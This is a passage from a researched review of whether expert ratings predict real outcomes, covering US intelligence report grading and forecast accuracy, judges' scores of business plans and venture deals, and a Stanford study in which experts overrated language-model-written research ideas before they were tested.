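Analytic Integrity and Standards (AIS), a group within ODNI, grades a random sample of reports every year and summarises the results for Congress. Riehle (2025), who worked for the US government as a counterintelligence analyst for over 30 years, describes the procedure in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*. Two graders separately score a report on each standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). They then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar process. Its graders come from a different division than the report's author, so they may know little about the subject.

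A written guide sets out what a report needs for each grade. On the fourth standard, for example, graders look for plausible alternatives and some discussion of their likelihood, assumptions or implications. Checking that the report has a section on alternatives is much quicker than finding out whether the analyst missed an important one, because to do that a grader has to think through the problem almost from scratch.

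AIS normally leaves out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to determine. The rating scale includes it, but the possible marks are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These describe how firmly the analyst committed to a judgment, so a grader can assign them without knowing whether the judgment was right.

### Whether reviewers agree

According to Marcoci and colleagues, the belief that the directive improves analysis relies on three assumptions: different people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. The first assumption concerns inter-rater reliability, and the third concerns predictive validity.

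The team's largest test of the first assumption had 15 raters and 64 reports. The raters had or were studying for postgraduate degrees in the humanities and had experience marking essays, but they had never used the scale. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. After two hours of training, each rater independently scored all the reports over four days.

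| Raters averaged | Reliability (intraclass correlation) | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

The team advises agencies to use at least three raters and to treat a single person's rating with extreme caution. Three is a bare minimum, since the reliability with three raters, 0.61, is only just "good" and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.80. In AIS, two graders agree on a score and a third reviews it, so its ratings may be more or less reliable than an average of three independent scores.

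Removing the standard on visual information raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Raters found this standard hard to apply to these problems, and it had little to do with good reasoning.

The reports varied a lot in quality, so the poor agreement between single raters probably isn't due to the reports being too similar. Real reports may be harder to grade than answers to self-contained puzzles, but professional graders have more experience with the scale, so it is hard to say whether they would agree more or less.

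### Whether a high rating means good reasoning

In a discussion after the experiment, raters complained that the scale rewarded the appearance of good reasoning, a kind of problem that adding raters doesn't solve. A report could gain marks for using headings to separate evidence from assumptions, even if it separated them badly. It could also score highly for a clear message without answering the question. One rater pointed out that an analyst who made a mistake in explaining a probability lost marks, while one who gave no explanation got a "fair".

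Marcoci and colleagues tested the second assumption more directly by comparing ratings on the scale with experts' overall opinions of the same reports. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to read the scale, then used it to grade 27 reports. Their scores correlated at only 0.29 with the experts' ratings. In the second, 36 other students practised in small groups for 45 minutes before grading 13 of the same reports. Their scores correlated at 0.61 with the experts' ratings. The reliability of the average of three ratings also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

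Training may well have helped, but the design exaggerates its effect on reliability. Marcoci and colleagues chose those 13 reports because the first students had disagreed about them most, so agreement would probably have improved somewhat without any training. Each group of students that practised together then graded a single report. If one group had become lenient and another strict, all of a report's scores would have been high or low together, making the scale look more reliable than it was. With only 13 reports, the correlation of 0.61 with the experts is also very uncertain.

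The experts belonged to the project that produced the reports and knew the problems and their solutions, so their ratings may partly reflect whether a report reached the right answer. Even if they don't, a correlation between two opinions about reasoning can't show that either opinion predicts later outcomes.

The results also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. Untrained students' ratings had a reliability of 0.29 when every standard counted equally, but about zero under a second system that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning and set a minimum grade on each standard for each overall level. The second system is sensible in principle, because good charts shouldn't make up for terrible logic in a report.

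### The missing test of accuracy

The third assumption is that well-rated reports are more accurate. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, call it "a massive institutional bet". Marcoci and colleagues left it for a later study, and nobody seems to have published any direct evidence on it. Riehle's 2025 survey of how agencies evaluate their analysis cites no study that correlates tradecraft ratings with accuracy, though an agency may have run one privately.

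Riehle describes a declassified 2016 report in which AIS assessed accuracy separately from the other standards, so AIS could correlate the two if it kept both kinds of marks for the same reports. AIS judged that 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. It also classed 45% of judgments as unclear. The 87% is weak evidence of skill, because analysts who usually forecast no change will usually be right.

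An easier test would use the invented problems. They have known solutions, so researchers could check whether higher-rated reports reached the right answer more often. This would not show whether the ratings predict accuracy on real forecasts, where no one has all the relevant information.

Intelligence agencies have been reluctant to measure the accuracy of their forecasts. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) say that many people in the intelligence community prefer to evaluate analysis by critical review. Lehner et al. argue that experts who rely only on critical reviews of their own work often learn the wrong lessons.

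A 1951 review by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee shows why accuracy is hard to measure. The committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". Because the count covered only written forecasts, it left out the Berlin Blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South, which the committee had completely missed. The reviewers also admitted that they had worded some assessments vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error.

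Forecasts can also change the outcome. Riehle writes that General Martin Herem, the commander of Estonia's defence forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job. If the intelligence service warns of a war, the army will mobilise, which may deter the attack and make the warning look like a false alarm.

### Turning words into probabilities

Most intelligence forecasts use phrases such as "likely" or "cannot rule out" instead of numbers. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a way to score such forecasts. They list the events a document forecasts, leaving out conditional ones. Several readers then write down the probability they think the document implies for each event, ignoring their own opinions. Other people, who haven't seen the document or these probabilities,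 research whether each event happened. The average of the readers' probabilities can then be scored like a numerical forecast.

For example, a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq said that Syria continued to provide a safe haven for Iraqi Baathists. Three readers took this to imply probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70% that Syria would do so until mid-2009, for an average of 85%. Both raters judged that it had. The estimate also described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put the implied chance that Turkey would succeed at 70%, 30% and 50%. The raters disagreed about whether Turkey had succeeded, so this forecast got no score.

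Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 237 forecasts in 14 documents, most of them from the private intelligence company Stratfor. For the 201 forecasts that all three main readers could interpret, the reliability of a single reader was 0.70, compared with 0.37 for a single rating of a report's reasoning. Readers seem to agree more about what a forecast means than about how good the argument for it is, although the two figures come from different documents and people.

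One weakness is that readers interpreted most of these documents years after publication, when they may have known what happened. Someone who knows that an event occurred may read "a fair chance" as a higher probability. This problem is smaller for the three documents from 2011, because Lehner and colleagues had readers interpret them while most of the forecast period was still ahead.

By 2010, Lehner's team had scored forecasts from ten documents. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated or implied probabilities suggested. Lehner and colleagues' 2010 paper reported that events forecast in stronger language occurred more often.

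### Reports compared with a prediction market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used a similar method to compare 41 classified reports with an internal prediction market. Thousands of people across a group of US intelligence agencies had joined the market, and several hundred traded regularly, using points instead of money. The reports came out between 2012 and 2014 and represented the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies.

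Stastny and Lehner drew 99 forecasts from these reports and posted them as questions on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not worked on the reports inferred probabilities from the text, with one to four analysts per question. The market was more accurate. On average, its prices were 0.302 away from the outcome, and the probabilities inferred from the reports were 0.416 away.

| Probability | Reports: forecasts | Reports: share that happened | Market: forecasts | Market: share that happened |
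|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

These figures give an AUC of about 0.67 for the reports and 0.82 for the market. Both estimates are uncertain because only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Both methods also greatly overestimated how often events would happen. Forecasting a zero probability for every event would have given an average error of about 0.18, much lower than either method's. Such forecasts would never warn of an event, but the comparison shows how much of the error came from forecasting too many events.

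Some of the inaccuracy might come from questions that were narrower than the reports, but the inferred probabilities were no more accurate on the 28 questions that kept the reports' looser wording. In an invented example, Stastny and Lehner show how a warning of widespread violence might become a question about whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. Readers who took the general warning seriously could easily overestimate the probability of the narrower event.

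Traders also had newer information, since questions went onto the market between 13 and 237 days after a report's publication, but this probably explains only a small part of the market's advantage. Longer delays meant more new information, yet the advantage shrank from 0.170 for delays of 35 days or less to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. The readers also made a second estimate of what each report implied in light of current events, which reduced their average error only from 0.416 to 0.394.

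### Mandel's criticism

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argues that the probabilities readers inferred from the reports may not represent those reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast on the same question and scale before opening a report, and Mandel doubts that readers could then ignore that forecast. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the personal forecasts and the inferred probabilities, and concludes that the study effectively compared the market with five individual analysts.

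Readers' own opinions probably did influence how they interpreted the reports, but the correlation overstates how much. Experienced analysts will often agree with a report because they and its writers know many of the same facts, and this alone would produce a correlation. Stastny and Lehner used a test that partly avoids this problem by comparing readers of the same report. If a reader's own forecast was above the average inferred probability, the probability they inferred was usually above it too, and likewise for forecasts below it. The two were on the same side of that average 61% of the time, when 50% would suggest no influence. Stastny and Lehner call this effect small, but under a normal distribution, 61% corresponds very roughly to a correlation of 0.34, which is large enough to matter.

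Mandel also calculated Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Probabilities inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Market | 0.188 |

The probabilities that readers inferred from the reports scored no better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The readers' own forecasts were clearly better, so the readers weren't simply repeating them when they inferred the reports' probabilities. Either the reports' forecasts were poor, or the readers added errors when they turned the text into numbers. There is good reason to suspect the second, because on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. But a report that experienced analysts interpret so differently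 isn't much use as a forecast, even if its writers had an accurate one in mind.

Mandel's strongest point concerns the market. Individual analysts who hadn't yet read the report were about as accurate as the market, so the study provides little evidence that pooling many people's opinions was what made the market better than the reports. People also choose to join a prediction market and pick their own questions, while analysts usually write about the topics their managers assign. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who use conventional methods, with some analysts stating numerical probabilities from the start. (Stastny and Lehner published a reply to his criticism.)

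### Canadian forecasts

Intelligence forecasts did much better in a study by Mandel and Barnes (2014) of a Canadian government division that covered the Middle East and Africa. Two outside experts judged the outcomes. Riehle reports that in 5% of cases the analysts wrongly forecast that an event wouldn't happen, and in 7% they wrongly forecast that it would. But only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough for the experts to judge whether they were right.

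Stastny and Lehner compare the studies using a calibration index, the average squared gap between the probabilities and how often the events happened, where 0 is a perfect score. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.016, compared with 0.047 for the US market and 0.097 for the US reports. The typical gap, which is the square root of the score, was about 13 percentage points for the Canadian forecasts and 31 for the US reports.

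The Canadian study used numerical probabilities, so nobody had to infer them from words. This may have helped, but it probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because the inferred probabilities in Lehner and colleagues' 2012 study scored 0.018, almost as well as the Canadian ones. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard, and Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were better calibrated on easier questions. Mandel adds that the Canadian analysts were more underconfident when a forecast mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because they expected to be held accountable for mistakes.

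### Indirect evidence on reasoning and accuracy

None of these accuracy studies graded the reasoning in the reports, so they can't show whether better-rated reports are more accurate. The 41 US reports were well regarded, but the forecasts readers took from them were poor, which suggests that a report can impress experts without conveying an accurate forecast. They weren't compared with less well-regarded reports, though, which might have done even worse.

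US agencies encourage *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step procedures that make analysts write out their thinking so that others can criticise it. Marcoci and colleagues describe a review by Coulthart of 12 such techniques. Researchers had studied only six, and only three had credible research behind them. One of the three had consistently worked in experiments. Marcoci and colleagues also cite concerns that a technique may replace overconfidence with underconfidence, and that breaking a judgment into many small steps creates more chances for error. Requiring analysts to show their reasoning may therefore make that reasoning easier to grade without making their conclusions more accurate.

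The market study also provides slight evidence that the argument in a report can be useful even when its forecast isn't. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the one that the report implied, and they became more accurate in 32 of them. When they moved towards the report's forecast, they became more accurate in only 72 of 153 cases. Stastny and Lehner think that readers learned from the analysis of causes and sometimes drew a better conclusion from it than the report's authors had.

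The changes may have improved accuracy simply because about 82% of the events never happened, so a reader who lowered a forecast for any reason was likely to become more accurate. If all 37 changes had been downward, about 30 would have been improvements by chance alone. Stastny and Lehner could check this by separating the readers who raised their forecasts from those who lowered them.

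## Judges' scores of business plans and later company performance

Researchers can compare judges' scores of business plans with whether the companies survived years later, how many people they employed and how much money they made. These outcomes depend mostly on customers, whereas a paper's citations come from the same community as its referees. Some studies also follow applicants who won nothing, so a prize can't explain why some of those companies did better than others.

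### A national competition in Nigeria

In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (2019), McKenzie and Sansone studied the first round of YouWiN!, a competition for Nigerians aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a business. The round drew 23,844 applications in 2011. The organisers offered the best 6,000 applicants a four-day course, and 4,517 people then submitted full business plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus spreadsheets.

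The Nigerian office of the accounting firm PwC and a centre linked to Lagos Business School each chose ten judges. The judges knew local business conditions and practised on sample plans first. They typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on a plan and did not see the applicant's name. They scored each plan on ten criteria, including the owner's management skills, the market, the finances and an overall opinion of the firm's chances. The judges were told to identify the firms most likely to succeed, so they were trying to predict roughly what the researchers later measured.

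An outside team rescored 204 of the plans. On a 100-point scale, its average score was within 0.4 points of the judges' average, so the two groups were about equally strict, but they could still have preferred different plans.

The 2,400 applicants with the highest scores became semi-finalists. Of these, 480 won on their scores, and the organisers drew another 720 winners at random from the rest. Grants averaged almost $50,000. The non-winners are useful to study because the random draw left many applicants with high-scoring plans without grants. Three years after the applications, surveyors found out what had happened to 85% of the firms in the study. About 94% of the winners were running a business, compared with 58% of the non-winners. Because the grants helped firms survive and grow, McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately.

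Among the 1,077 non-winners, the judges' scores had no significant relation to survival, employment, sales or profits. The large sample makes this a strong result. A score one standard deviation (11 points) higher was associated with a 0.2 percentage point lower chance of survival, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was a chance only about 3 percentage points higher. These figures are hard to reconcile with a correlation above about 0.06, and the limits for employment and profits are similar. Even if the scores' reliability were only 0.3, correcting for it would raise the limit for survival to just 0.11.

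Range restriction doesn't explain much either, since the non-winners' scores ran from 2 to 73 out of 100. The judges might still have been able to distinguish these applicants from the roughly 18,000 eliminated in the first stage.

Winners with better scores employed more people, about one more worker per standard deviation of score (a correlation of about 0.10), but they had also received larger grants. Accounting for grant size cuts the estimate by nearly half and makes it statistically insignificant, although it becomes significant again when the analysis includes facts about the owner. The scores had no significant relation to the winners' survival, sales or profits.

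Marks for one of the ten criteria, the owner's ability to manage, predicted all four outcomes among non-winners, even after correcting for the number of criteria tested. But they predicted none of the outcomes among winners, and the judges' overall opinion predicted none in either group.

### Judges against simple models

McKenzie and Sansone then tried to predict the outcomes without the judges. They used single facts, such as the owner's score on the Raven test, a set of 12 abstract reasoning puzzles. They also used two short lists of facts that economists had thought important, one from McKenzie's earlier work and one from the Ghanaian study *Identifying Gazelles* (Fafchamps and Woodruff, 2014). Finally, they gave three machine-learning methods 566 possible predictors. They fitted each model to 80% of the firms and tested it on the other 20%.

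| Basis of the prediction | Non-winners' survival predicted correctly | Variation in non-winners' profits explained | Variation in winners' profits explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every firm | 58.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges' score | 58.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Raven test | 67.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| McKenzie's list | 63.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Fafchamps and Woodruff's list | 67.1% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
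| Machine learning (three methods) | 60.2–66.2% | 9.2–13.1% | 0.1–1.3% |

All the models below the first row also include whether the firm already existed as a variable. The profit figures are on a scale similar to a logarithm.

The best models' predictions of non-winners' profits had a correlation of about 0.35 with actual profits. Adding the judges' scores to the models didn't improve the predictions for non-winners. Men, people in their thirties and people with high Raven scores tended to do better. Machine learning gained little from its hundreds of extra variables, partly because it often selected the same kinds of facts as the economists did.

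The survival test used only 216 firms, so the gap between the judges and the Raven test is 18 correct predictions. The models had the advantage of learning from the outcomes of other firms in the same competition, which the judges couldn't do. They also had applicants' age and gender, which the judges didn't know, but the models still did better when McKenzie and Sansone removed that information. The Raven scores came from surveys after the competition, so an organiser who wanted to use them would have to test applicants in person.

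None of the models could predict the winners' profits. Much of their success with non-winners came from predicting who would have a business at all, which was little help with winners because nearly all of them had one.

### Judges who questioned the owners

Judges did better in Ghana. *Gazelles in Ghana*, a summary from the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, reports on 335 owners of very small businesses in Accra and Tema. Each wrote a plan of six to eight pages and defended it before a panel of three or four judges. Fafchamps and Woodruff surveyed the owners one and two years later and found that the panels' scores helped to predict growth even after accounting for the owner's ability and other survey answers. The survey answers explained more of the variation in growth than the panels' scores did.

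Several differences could explain why the Ghanaian judges improved predictions and the Nigerian ones mostly didn't. The Ghanaian judges could question the owners, and the study had several judges' opinions of each owner. The Ghanaian businesses had also been running for nine years on average, whereas 63% of the Nigerian applicants were proposing new ones. An established business gives judges a record to ask about and makes prediction easier in general. McKenzie and Sansone report that the Ghanaian models, which included earlier sales and profits, explained 14% of the variation in profits and 46% in employment.

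Learning how the panel had rated them may have affected the owners. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, raise this concern about the Ghanaian study and about a study of Canadian inventions, where expert ratings also predicted commercial success. The prize in Ghana, management training, probably does not explain the link between scores and growth, because Fafchamps and Woodruff found that the training had no positive effect on growth 14 months later.

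### Short summaries at MIT

Scott and colleagues studied a setting where the entrepreneurs never learned the result. The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives free advice to people there who want to start a company. Between 2005 and 2012, a staff member wrote a short summary of each new idea, with little information about the founders, and sent it to all the active mentors. Most of the mentors were experienced entrepreneurs and executives, and each decided independently whether to volunteer for the venture.

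Scott and colleagues measured an idea's perceived quality by the share of mentors who volunteered. The average was 4.5%, or about six of 144 mentors. The service initially gave each venture two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered, so popular ideas got little or no extra help. Popularity still predicted success when Scott and colleagues counted only the volunteers who never met the venture.

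Of the 652 ventures, 22.4% eventually had regular sales. The chance of this was 5.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of mentor interest, or 3.8 points after Scott and colleagues adjusted for industry, the founder's background and other factors. These differences correspond to correlations of roughly 0.13 and 0.09. The chance was similar across the bottom three-fifths of ventures by mentor interest and rose in the top two-fifths, so the mentors seem to have recognised good ideas, not just avoided hopeless ones.

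Mentor interest predicted success almost only in industries that do a lot of research, which were hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. It did not predict success for consumer products, consumer websites and apps, or business software. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020), reports the same difference among 537 ventures in high-growth industries.

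Scott and colleagues think this is because a company built on a patent or a laboratory result usually ends up selling something close to its original idea. A web company can try one product after another at little cost, and may end up with a business that the mentors never read about. If this explanation is right, the mentors may have judged the original web ideas well.

In the research-heavy industries, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in the venture's own industry didn't predict success, while interest from the other mentors did. But each venture had about 30 of these specialists and 110 other mentors, so the share of specialists who were interested was a much noisier measure. The result is therefore better evidence for asking many people than for avoiding specialists.

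### Venture capital firms

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, have more information than the MIT mentors and more to lose. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, compared the scores one successful firm gave its deals at the time of investment with the deals' outcomes. According to Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, the scores were unrelated to the outcomes, while Scott and colleagues describe the relation as weak.

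Kerr and colleagues argue that an entrepreneur's chance of success is unknowable until someone invests. The scores alone can't establish that, because they cover only deals the firm liked enough to fund. The MIT data contain the same pattern. Mentor interest predicted success across all the ventures but not among the roughly 120 that later raised money from professional investors. An analysis of a sample that small would detect a correlation of 0.1 about one time in five.

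Jang and Kaplan avoided some of this range restriction by including companies that a firm turned down. They obtained the records of a Chicago firm that considered 8,815 young companies between 2015 and 2021, scored 366 of them and invested in 114. They then looked up how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024.

About 10% of all the companies raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those the firm scored and rejected and 32% of those it funded. Among the scored companies, the correlation between getting the firm's money and raising that much was about 0.2. Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm had some ability to select successful companies, though with a lot of error. Kerr and colleagues found a less favourable result, but the two findings don't directly conflict, because Kerr and colleagues had no rejected companies to compare.

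The firm may have caused some of the gap between funded and rejected companies, since it expected to help the companies it funded raise more money. Jang and Kaplan think the firm's selection of companies is the more likely explanation, because the firm didn't focus on operational advice and many of the companies it rejected got venture capital elsewhere.

Later funding is a weaker outcome measure than profit because it partly reflects another investor's opinion. Among the firm's own investments, though, companies that raised more tended to produce better returns. Of the 26 companies that raised at least $10 million, 13 were worth more than three times what the firm had paid, compared with six of the 63 that raised less.

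The firm gave separate scores for a company's team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. The team score predicted whether a company would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise more than $10 million or survive. The market and product scores predicted those later outcomes better. The firm still preferred companies with strong teams when choosing investments, so it may have given the team too much weight. Jang and Kaplan caution that these results are noisy.

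### The effect of a few very large successes

Returns on start-up investments are very uneven. Scott and colleagues cite figures from Kerr and colleagues on American start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. Investors lost money on 55% of them, and the most successful 6% produced half of the total gross return.

A single success of this kind can determine the correlation for a whole study. Suppose that a firm scores and funds 100 companies, of which 99 return nothing and one returns a fortune. The correlation between scores and returns is then

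r = z / √99

where z is how many standard deviations the successful company's score was above the average. The size of the fortune cancels out, and the other 99 scores matter only through their mean and standard deviation. If the successful company scored two standard deviations above average, r is 0.20. If it had an average score, r is zero, and if it scored one standard deviation below average, r is −0.10. Even if it had the best score of all, which would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, r would be only 0.25. A low correlation with returns is therefore compatible with picking the one company that mattered, and a repeat of the study could easily give a different answer.

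Average returns are just as unstable. If 6% of companies are big successes, an investor who picks 20 at random has a 29% chance of getting none and a 34% chance of getting two or more. An investor who is twice as good at finding them would still get none about 8% of the time. One fund's results are therefore weak evidence of its skill, just as a journal's rejection of a few famous papers is weak evidence about its editors' judgment.

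In Jang and Kaplan's data, the 63 investments in companies that raised less than $10 million returned an average of 2.5 times the money invested, but the median was 1.0. Without one company, which sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment, the average would be about 1.4.

McKenzie and Sansone had the same difficulty when they imagined an investor taking a share of profits from 21 of the Nigerian winners. Choosing the 21 by the judges' scores gave total profits of 4.1 million naira a month, slightly less than the 4.8 million from choosing at random. Choosing by the Raven test gave 19.4 million, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 million to 41.1 million.

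Researchers can get steadier results by taking logarithms of the outcomes or by using a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a firm survived. The Nigerian judges' scores also failed to predict survival, so a few outliers can't explain their poor results. But these measures give less weight to the very large successes that produce most of an investor's return, and a judge who predicts survival well may be no help in finding those successes.

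As with grant proposals, disagreement among the judges may reveal promise that an average score hides. For example, many people dismissed Airbnb as outlandish at first. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius found that disagreement among judges at start-up competitions itself predicted success.

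## Expert ratings of AI research ideas before and after they are tested

In a grant programme or a start-up competition, the people who write a plan usually carry it out, so a good result may reflect the plan or the team. AI research makes it easier to separate the two, because one researcher can test another's written idea within a few months. A group at Stanford University had experts rate ideas, had other researchers test them, and then had experts rate the results. A language model had written about half of the ideas, so the group could also check whether experts judge a model's ideas as accurately as a person's.

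### Ratings of untested ideas

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same group. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) collected ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting, or instructing, a language model for purposes such as reducing bias or writing better code. Forty-nine researchers wrote one idea each, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the remaining ideas in a tournament.

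Experts rated the ideas without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the agent chose from a large pool of candidates while each person contributed a single idea. The people also came up with their ideas on the spot, so these may not have been their best. The result holds for the ideas reviewers saw, but it doesn't show that the model is more creative than an expert with time to think.

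The Stanford group acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed having researchers carry out the ideas to see whether the ratings predicted how the projects turned out.

### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to test ideas from human experts and an AI model. Each researcher chose some topics they knew and received a random idea from one of them, without being told its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviews per project.

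Both sets of reviewers scored novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. In scoring effectiveness, reviewers of untested ideas predicted how well the method would work, while reviewers of finished papers judged how well it had worked.

| Scale | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Change | Model's ideas: before | Model's ideas: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
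| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before testing, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four scales. Their scores then fell significantly more on every scale and ended up slightly below those of the human ideas. The final effectiveness score of 4.13 lies between the review form's descriptions of a 3 (mostly no better than existing methods) and a 5 (mixed results with small gains).

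The paper reviewers may have been stricter than the idea reviewers. If they were equally strict with both groups, subtracting the change in the human ideas' scores removes the effect. After this subtraction, the model's ideas still show a fall of 1.35 points in overall score. This fall doesn't look like regression to the mean, in which items chosen for their high scores do worse the next time because some of those scores were lucky. Researchers received their ideas at random, not based on ratings, so lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out within each group.

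Careless work on the model's ideas probably doesn't explain the gap either. The reviewers scored how faithfully each project followed its idea and how good the code was, and the two groups had nearly identical averages on both. Researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, which might account for a little of the gap. Dropouts could also have affected the results, since only 43 of the 66 people who joined the study finished. One project stopped because its idea was too vague, and Si and colleagues attribute the other departures to personal reasons.

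It is unclear whether the human ideas were better. After testing, they scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than the model's ideas, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. In another test, Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent and found that the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But several reviews of one paper reflect the same strengths and faults, so they provide less evidence than the same number of reviews of different papers. There is much stronger evidence that experts had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones.

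### Whether the ratings predicted which ideas would do well

Experts could rate model-written ideas too highly as a group and still give the best ones the highest scores. To check this, Si and colleagues correlated the scores from before and after the ideas were tested, separately for each group.

| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19) | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
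| Model's (24) | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

These correlations are close to zero, and half of them are slightly negative. They would probably be even lower across all 43 ideas combined, because the group with higher ratings before testing had lower ratings afterward.

Reviewers' forecasts of effectiveness for the 19 human ideas were accurate on average, with a mean of 4.83 against the 4.78 the papers later received. But the correlation between forecasts and later scores was only 0.02, so the forecasts were almost no help in choosing which ideas would work.

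The samples are too small for precise estimates. For the model's ideas, the correlation of −0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.09, so it does not establish that ideas rated as more exciting do worse. Averaging the two groups' correlations for the overall score gives about 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. This interval rules out a strong correlation but is compatible with the weak positive ones that studies of grants and journals have found.

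Noise in both sets of scores also pulls the correlations towards zero. The outcome is another group's opinion, and experts who review the same paper often disagree. Even so, the low correlations are somewhat surprising. Both groups of reviewers had similar backgrounds and used similar forms, so shared tastes should have made their scores agree more than the ideas' real quality would justify. Low-rated ideas were also as likely to be tested as high-rated ones, so the study avoids the range restriction that affects research on funded grants.

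Effectiveness is the scale closest to a measurement, because reviewers based it on experimental results. Their overall scores for the papers correlated at 0.65 with effectiveness but at 0.77 with excitement, so the overall scores still partly reflected taste. Zhang and colleagues' MLRC-Bench measures performance directly in seven machine-learning competitions, where AI agents propose a method and then run it on a hidden test. Ratings of the methods' novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with their measured performance, so the ratings did not predict performance, though they may have been accurate judgments of novelty.

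All the ideas in the Stanford study concerned prompting, which takes few resources to test. Experts might judge ideas that involve training new models more accurately, because theory and past results could offer more guidance, or less accurately if those projects have more ways to fail. The results also depend on the agent that wrote the ideas. A newer model might write ideas that hold up better when tested, or ideas that are only more persuasive.

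### What misled the reviewers

Researchers left out some of the proposals' most appealing parts when they carried out the projects. One of the model's ideas was to have a language model play roles suited to different cultures and have native speakers judge the results. A reviewer of the proposal said this evaluation could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used automatic scoring instead of native speakers to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand.

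Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. People seem to have been better at proposing work that someone could do in three months. But leaving out those six ideas hardly changed the results, so impractical evaluations explain only a small part of the gap. Researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, and none altered the proposed method.

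More generally, reviewers of untested ideas often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea was exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Another said the outcome was hard to predict, but the paper would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments succeeded. This assumption can greatly inflate a score. Suppose an idea would deserve an 8 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, and it has a 30% chance of working. Its expected score is 4.5, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8.

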